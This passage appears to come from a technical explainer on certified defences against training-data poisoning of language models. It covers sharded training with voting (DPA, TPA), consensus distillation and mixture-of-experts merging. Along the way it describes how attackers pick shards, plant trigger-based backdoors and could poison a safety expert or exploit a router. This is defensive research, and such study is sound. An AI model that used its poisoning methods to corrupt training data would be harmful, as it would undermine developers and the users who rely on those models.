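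Levine and Feizi used the sum of a picture's pixel values as a hash. This lets an attacker easily choose the picture's shard, because making one pixel one step brighter moves the picture to the next shard. Wang and Feizi say this has led researchers to assume wrongly that attackers can easily target a particular base model under any such defence. They propose a hash that multiplies each pixel value by a random weight, sums the results and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime number larger than 2⁴⁸. They use two such hashes together, and the chance that any two of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures get the same pair of values is about 10⁻¹⁷.

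Even if the hash avoids collisions, an attacker who knows its weights can target a shard by making slight changes to a picture and recomputing its shard until the picture lands in the intended one. With 10 shards, this takes about 10 attempts on average. The weights therefore have to be secret, and it is safest to draw them at random after collecting the data. The certificate is valid for any fixed hash chosen independently of the data, so secrecy doesn't weaken it.

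Hashing each document's source instead of its contents would also limit the attacker's choice. If all 250 documents come from one website, those documents can change only one vote. The defender then doesn't need 25 documents per shard to be too few to work.

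## Can language models be trained on shards?

Developers can fine-tune small language models on shards and get strong certificates, although nobody has measured how much this reduces their accuracy. Pretraining is harder. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have pretrained a language model on shards to protect it from poisoning, and a useful certificate would require very small shards.

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker published what they describe as the first certificates for generated text, using a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). The defender starts from a pretrained model, which they have to trust, and fine-tunes a separate copy on each shard of the suspect data. The copies then vote on the output.

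### Voting on text

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. DPA can treat the choice of the next token as a classification with about 50,000 classes, one for each token in the vocabulary. But a certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. If an attacker can change the third token, the models vote on the tenth in a different context, and the certificate no longer applies.

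Treating each complete answer as a class doesn't work well either. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and two models whose answers have the same meaning will rarely use exactly the same words. The votes would be spread over so many answers that the winner would have barely more votes than the runner-up.

Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on each token in turn. Each model receives the prompt and the tokens chosen so far and votes for the next one, and the winning token is added to the text. The certified radius of a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it. An attack no larger than this radius can't change the first token, so the models see the same context when they vote on the second. It can't change the second token either, and so on to the end of the passage. If 99 tokens have a radius of 40 and one has a radius of 2, the passage has a radius of 2, so longer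 passages usually have weaker certificates.

Each vote must also be reproducible. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the defender has to fix the random choices in advance or always take each model's most probable token.

Voting by token can give odd results even without an attacker. Suppose 100 models answer a question, and 40 start with "Yes", 30 with "No" and 30 with "Never". "Yes" wins although 60 models started with a negative word, and all 100 must then continue from "Yes". A proper ensemble would combine the models' probabilities for whole texts. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that the exact calculation is generally intractable, so they approximate it by sampling.

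Ghitu and Wicker also tried having each model write several tokens on its own before the models vote on the whole phrase. The models wait for one another less often this way, but their votes are spread over more options as the phrases get longer.

### Stability and validity

An attack can change a model's output without doing harm, for example by making an answer begin with "To clean this" instead of "You should clean this". Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two properties. Stability means that no attack of a given size can change any token. Validity means that no attack of that size can produce a harmful output that the defender specified in advance.

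For example, suppose 20 models vote on the token after "Mix the bleach with", and the harmful token is "ammonia". Water wins ties.

| Token | Votes before the attack | Votes after six changes |
|---|---|---|
| water | 9 | 5 |
| cold | 7 | 5 |
| plain | 4 | 4 |
| ammonia | 0 | 6 |

The stability radius is only 1, because two changed votes would make "cold" the winner. Making "ammonia" win takes more changes, since it has to beat every other token. The attacker needs the fewest changes by always taking votes from the leader. That means two votes from "water", which brings it level with "cold", and then two from each, for a total of six. After only five changes, "ammonia" would have five votes, while "water" and "cold" would share 11, so one of them would still be ahead. The validity radius is therefore 5. DPA's formula, applied only to "water" and "ammonia", would give 4, because it leaves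 out the votes needed to overtake "cold".

TPA does this calculation for any set of votes, but Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula needs a correction if the harmful token already has votes. It gives the number of votes the token must end up with, not the number the attacker must change. If 20 models split 11 to 9 between a safe token and a harmful one, the formula gives 10, but changing two votes is enough. Published validity radii could therefore be too high where the harmful token already had votes, unless the code subtracts them.

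Validity also covers only outputs the defender has thought of. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach". Validity is most useful when the defender can list every harmful output, as with software commands.

### Tool calls with 500 shards

Language models can use other programs, for example to search a calendar or make a payment, by writing structured commands called tool calls. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on 50,000 examples of requests involving 150 tools. They split the examples into 500 shards of 100.

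They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 parameters, the correction is the product of two narrow tables, here each eight numbers wide. LoRA therefore trains about 33,000 new parameters for that table instead of 4.2 million. In one version they adapted every layer, and in the other only the last three of 16.

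| Method | Correct tool | Median validity radius | Response time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 40% | not applicable | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 shards, all layers adapted | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 shards, last three layers adapted | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

For the validity certificate, Ghitu and Wicker counted every other valid tool call as harmful. With all layers adapted, an attacker would have to insert or remove at least 249 examples (0.5% of the training set) to cause a wrong call in the median case. The problem with the formula should matter less here, because most of the other 149 tools would have had no votes.

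The largest possible radius with 500 shards is 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous on at least half of the requests. Base models trained from scratch on images never agreed so closely. Here, all 500 models started from the same pretrained network, and each trained on fewer examples than there were tools. They probably learned general skills, such as how to format a call or match a request to a description, but little about individual tools.

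The experiment doesn't show how much splitting reduced accuracy, because Ghitu and Wicker don't report results for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. That model would have been trained on an average of 333 examples per tool. It might be much more accurate than the ensemble, or hardly more accurate if 100 examples are enough to learn the general skills.

Training all 500 copies took less than two hours on one GPU. Responses are slow because the GPU runs the 500 models one after another, at 0.3 seconds each. With enough GPUs running in parallel, responses could take 0.3 seconds, but each would still need 500 times as much computation as a single model would.

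Adapting only the last three layers reduces computation because the first 13 layers are then identical in all the models. The defender can run those 13 once and then run 500 versions of the last three, which takes 1,513 layer computations instead of 8,000, or about a fifth as many. In measurements, this version ran up to 5.9 times faster, but it was less accurate and its certificates were weaker.

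### Preference training with 20 shards

Ghitu and Wicker also used shards for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers. They trained three models of one to four billion parameters on Anthropic's public collection of answer pairs, split into 20 shards. The table gives the stability certificates for a plain vote. The first three columns show how often the certificate covered the first token of an answer, and the last three show the average number of tokens it covered, counting from the first.

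| Attack size | First token, OLMo-1B | First token, Gemma2-2B | First token, Qwen1.5-4B | Tokens, OLMo-1B | Tokens, Gemma2-2B | Tokens, Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% | 6.14 | 5.75 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 83.2% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 2.82 | 2.55 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 70.2% | 45.2% | 67.4% | 1.44 | 1.26 | 2.08 |
| 7 | 58.5% | 26.8% | 50.2% | 0.74 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

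Even against a single inserted example, the certificate covered only about six tokens, or part of a sentence. A run-off between the two leading tokens extended this to about eight. Against attacks of size 9, it certified the first token in 42% to 62% of answers. With 20 shards, no method based on these votes can certify tokens against attacks much larger than size 9.

The validity certificates covered longer passages. Ghitu and Wicker treated the less safe answer in each pair as the harmful output, and tested whether an attacker could force its next token even if the model had already written the earlier ones. On average, the certificates covered 20 to 25 tokens against attacks of size 1 and 8 or 9 tokens against attacks of size 9. These figures may be too high, because unsafe answers contain many ordinary words that some models would have voted for anyway.

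A collective certificate, which assumes one attack on 100 prompts at once, raised the validity figure at size 9 to at least 21 tokens. Ghitu and Wicker suggest using it for conversations. If a user asks "Are you sure?", an attacker has to make the model confirm its false answer, and influencing several responses takes more poison than influencing one. But an attacker who needs only one bad response, such as a payment to the wrong account, doesn't need the extra poison.

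When Ghitu and Wicker certified phrases of five tokens, later phrases were often more stable than earlier ones. The models tended to fall into standard refusals, such as an apology for being unable to help. According to Ghitu and Wicker, this effect strengthens as the number of shards rises and each model has less data. A model that refused every request in the same words would have nearly perfect stability, so these certificates need to be read alongside a measure of how useful the answers are, which the experiments don't include.

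Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning on examples is much more secure than preference training. Their evidence is weak because the two experiments used different tasks, models and numbers of shards.

### An attack on 10% of the preference data

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the same models against a real attack, one far too large for any of these certificates to cover. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model mention immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. They measured the attack's success as the increase in such mentions compared with a model trained on clean data.

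Splitting reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons. The single model did worst with OLMo-1B and Tesla, where splitting cut the rate from 48.9% to 5.73%. With Qwen1.5-4B and Immigration, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%.

About 10% of each shard was poisoned too, so the base models must have been trained on poisoned data. There are at least two other explanations. One is that if each model mentions Tesla at a different point in its answer, the word may never win a vote, even if every model would have mentioned it when writing alone.

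The other is that the base models had less training, with 250 steps each compared with 5,000 for the single model. For OLMo-1B, at 80 examples per step, the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and each base model about 2,000. Even 2,000 is many more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, but this behaviour may be harder to learn. Testing one base model alone would show how much the vote contributed, and training a single model on all the data for only 250 steps would show the effect of shorter training.

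### Can one model replace the ensemble?

A defender could avoid the cost of running many models by training one new model to imitate them. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Defense via Consensus*, for data from several suppliers, any of whom may have corrupted everything they supplied. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model, called a teacher, on each supplier's data.
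2. Use the teachers together to write new answers to all the prompts in the data.
3. Train a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, on the new answers.

In the second step, the simplest rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If one teacher has learned to mention Tesla and another hasn't, the word stays unlikely. In one test, two suppliers both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin them with a different odd word. Narang and colleagues report that the method kept habits the suppliers shared and suppressed those from only one supplier. The student behaved much like the combined teachers, but only one model had to run for each token.

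The lowest-probability rule also lets any supplier suppress a token. A poisoned teacher that assigns almost no probability to "Sorry" could remove refusals that all the other teachers had learned. To prevent this, Narang and colleagues propose a second rule, which moves a token's probability away from the starting model's only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction. A poisoned teacher can still stop the student from learning something new, but it has much less power to remove behavior the starting model already had.

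Neither rule has a certificate. The method relies on more suppliers teaching the wanted behaviour than any unwanted one, which the defender can't check in advance. A student trained on the answers of a DPA-style vote could have a certificate, but only if the prompts were trusted and every training answer was certified. An attack within the smallest certified radius of those answers would then leave the student's training data, and so the student, unchanged. If any answer had a radius of 0, one planted example could alter the training data and the proof would fail.

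### How small would pretraining shards be?

The largest training set in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues held 260 billion tokens. A certificate against 250 planted documents requires splitting it into 500 shards, which would leave 520 million tokens for each model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the full set.

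Such a model is extremely small. A 50,000-token vocabulary with 512 numbers per token takes 25.6 million parameters, so the defender would have to shrink the vocabulary or make the network narrower to leave room for the rest of the model.

More recent training runs have used much more text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports one trillion tokens for its own starting model and four trillion for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how much text each shard would get if these runs were split into 500 shards, and how much total text it would take to give every shard as much as the largest models had in the poisoning experiments.

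| Training text | Tokens per shard | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 520 million | 26 million |
| 1 trillion | 2 billion | 100 million |
| 4 trillion | 8 billion | 400 million |
| 130 trillion | 260 billion | 13 billion |

If the number of parameters stays in proportion to the data, such an ensemble of 500 models with 26 million parameters each has the same 13 billion parameters in total as the single model it replaces, and running it takes roughly the same computation per token. It would take more only if the defender used larger base models to recover some of the lost accuracy. An ensemble of fine-tuned models does take more, because every copy is as large as the original.

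If the attack stays at 250 documents, larger training sets allow larger shards. A shard of a four-trillion-token dataset would hold about 15 times as much text as a shard of the 260-billion-token one. The base models may therefore eventually be good enough for a task of fixed difficulty, such as sorting customer emails.

But people usually compare a model with the best alternative, and an unprotected model can train on all the text. With 500 shards, each base model has as much data as an unprotected model could use when datasets were 500 times smaller. If datasets tripled in size every year, the protected models would be nearly six years behind. The scaling laws also suggest that the disadvantage would persist, since splitting multiplies the loss from limited data by the same factor at every dataset size.

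Larger datasets also help only if the attack doesn't grow with them. Suppose an attacker controls 0.01% of the websites and can therefore supply 0.01% of the documents. To get a certificate, each shard can then contain at most 5,000 documents, however large the dataset is. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is five million tokens, far too few to pretrain a useful language model.

Copied text is another difficulty. If 50 websites copy one poisoned page, the certificate counts 50 insertions. Putting similar documents in the same shard would reduce this to one changed vote, but the DPA certificate would stay valid only if a planted page couldn't move other pages between shards. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) suggests such grouping for a related purpose, guaranteeing that a model won't reveal sensitive training examples. Its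 method also relies on models trained on different parts of the data, and so far it too is for fine-tuning, with pretraining left to future work.

### Models trained separately and then combined

Researchers have trained language models on separate data for other reasons, mostly to avoid constant communication between thousands of GPUs or to use data that its owners won't share. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest experiment to pretraining on shards. The researchers first trained one model on mixed text, then made eight copies and trained each on a different part of the data. To predict a token, they averaged the copies' probabilities, giving more weight to the copies that had best predicted the text so far.

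In the main version, each copy specialised in one kind of text, such as court opinions or scientific papers. A comparison version split the same text at random, much as a hash would. The table gives the average perplexity (lower is better) over 16 kinds of text. All three methods used the same total training computation.

| Parameters per model | One model | Eight random parts | Eight kinds of text |
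|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 24.7 | 19.8 |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| 750 million | 17.0 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 18.9 | 14.6 |

The randomly split ensemble did worse than a single model at every size, even though it had eight times as many parameters. Half of the training took place before the split, so each copy had processed a little over half as much text as the single model. Base models in a certified ensemble could share that first half only if its text was trusted, and without it they would probably do worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the randomly split models did badly because they made the same errors. Shared errors also limit how much voting helps image classifiers.

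Splitting the text by kind gave better results than training a single model, even without the shared first phase. In that case, the largest models reached a perplexity of 15.6. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) summarises later work that grouped the text automatically and found that the best number of specialised models rises with data and computation.

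However, specialised models are unsuitable for a certified vote. If only one of the eight was trained on court opinions, the other seven can outvote it on a legal question. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving the legal model most of the weight, but an attacker who poisons the legal data then controls the answer.

Newer systems combine separately trained models into one network, called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines separately trained models this way, averages the layers that the experts share, and then trains the whole network further. This last step exposes every part of the network to the combined data, so the parts are no longer independent.

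FlexOlmo omits the joint training. Shi and colleagues trained a public model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then adds an expert and trains it on 50 billion tokens of their own, while the public model stays frozen. About 95% of the text that influences any one expert is therefore shared with the other experts.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to later stages of training in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. Their method, BAR, adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to an existing chatbot. The experts share even more here, because they come from the same original model, some of their layers are averaged after training, and the router learns from a 5% sample of the fine-tuning data from every area.

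The table compares average benchmark scores out of 100. The two rows use different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| System | Combined experts | One model trained on all the data | Plain average of the models' parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo, four experts | 47.8 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| BAR, five experts | 49.1 | 50.5 | 6.5 |

Both systems come close to joint training. FlexOlmo beats a jointly trained model that used the same amount of computation, which scored 46.3. The jointly trained model in the table, which scored 51.5, used about twice as much. But these results are weak evidence of how well models trained from scratch on separate shards would perform, because the experts get most of their capability from a model they all share.

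Averaging the models' parameters directly worked badly. BAR's score of 6.5 is for models that were each trained on a large amount of new text before fine-tuning, which moved their parameters too far apart. Without that stage, the averaged model scored 36.9. In Li and colleagues' experiments, averaging models that had no shared first phase of training gave perplexities in the thousands.

### Why combining models is not the same as voting

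In DPA, a poisoned model can change only one vote, but averaging parameters puts no limit on how much it can change the result. If nine models have a value of 1 for some parameter and a poisoned one has 1,001, the average is 101. An attacker who controls only the data can't set a parameter directly, but there is no general proof of a limit on how far poisoned data can move it.

Averaging probabilities with equal weights allows a certificate, because each of k models can change a token's average probability by at most 1/k. If the leading token is ahead by more than 2r/k, an attack that reaches r models can't change which token is most probable. This protects the output only if the system always picks the most probable token. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, one poisoned model out of ten can give a harmful word a 10% chance by assigning it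 a probability of 1. Narang and colleagues similarly point out that averaging weakens an unwanted change from one source but doesn't block it.

The certificate also fails if the weights depend on the text, as they do in Branch-Train-Merge. Suppose an attacker poisons one of eight equally weighted models so that it assigns a prompt containing a trigger phrase 1,000 times the probability that each of the others does. After that prompt, the poisoned model has more than 99% of the weight. A router creates the same risk, because a poisoned expert may learn to attract the tokens it was trained to corrupt.

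Much of a chatbot's safety can depend on one part of its training data. Adding BAR's safety expert raised the chatbot's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. An attacker who poisoned that expert's data could undo much of this gain, and no other expert specialises in safety.

FlexOlmo offers a different kind of protection, because a developer can remove an expert at any time, along with everything the network learned from that expert's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the network got worse at writing news but performed about as well as before on most unrelated tasks. A developer could therefore drop an expert trained on a supplier's poisoned data without retraining the rest, but only after discovering the poisoning.
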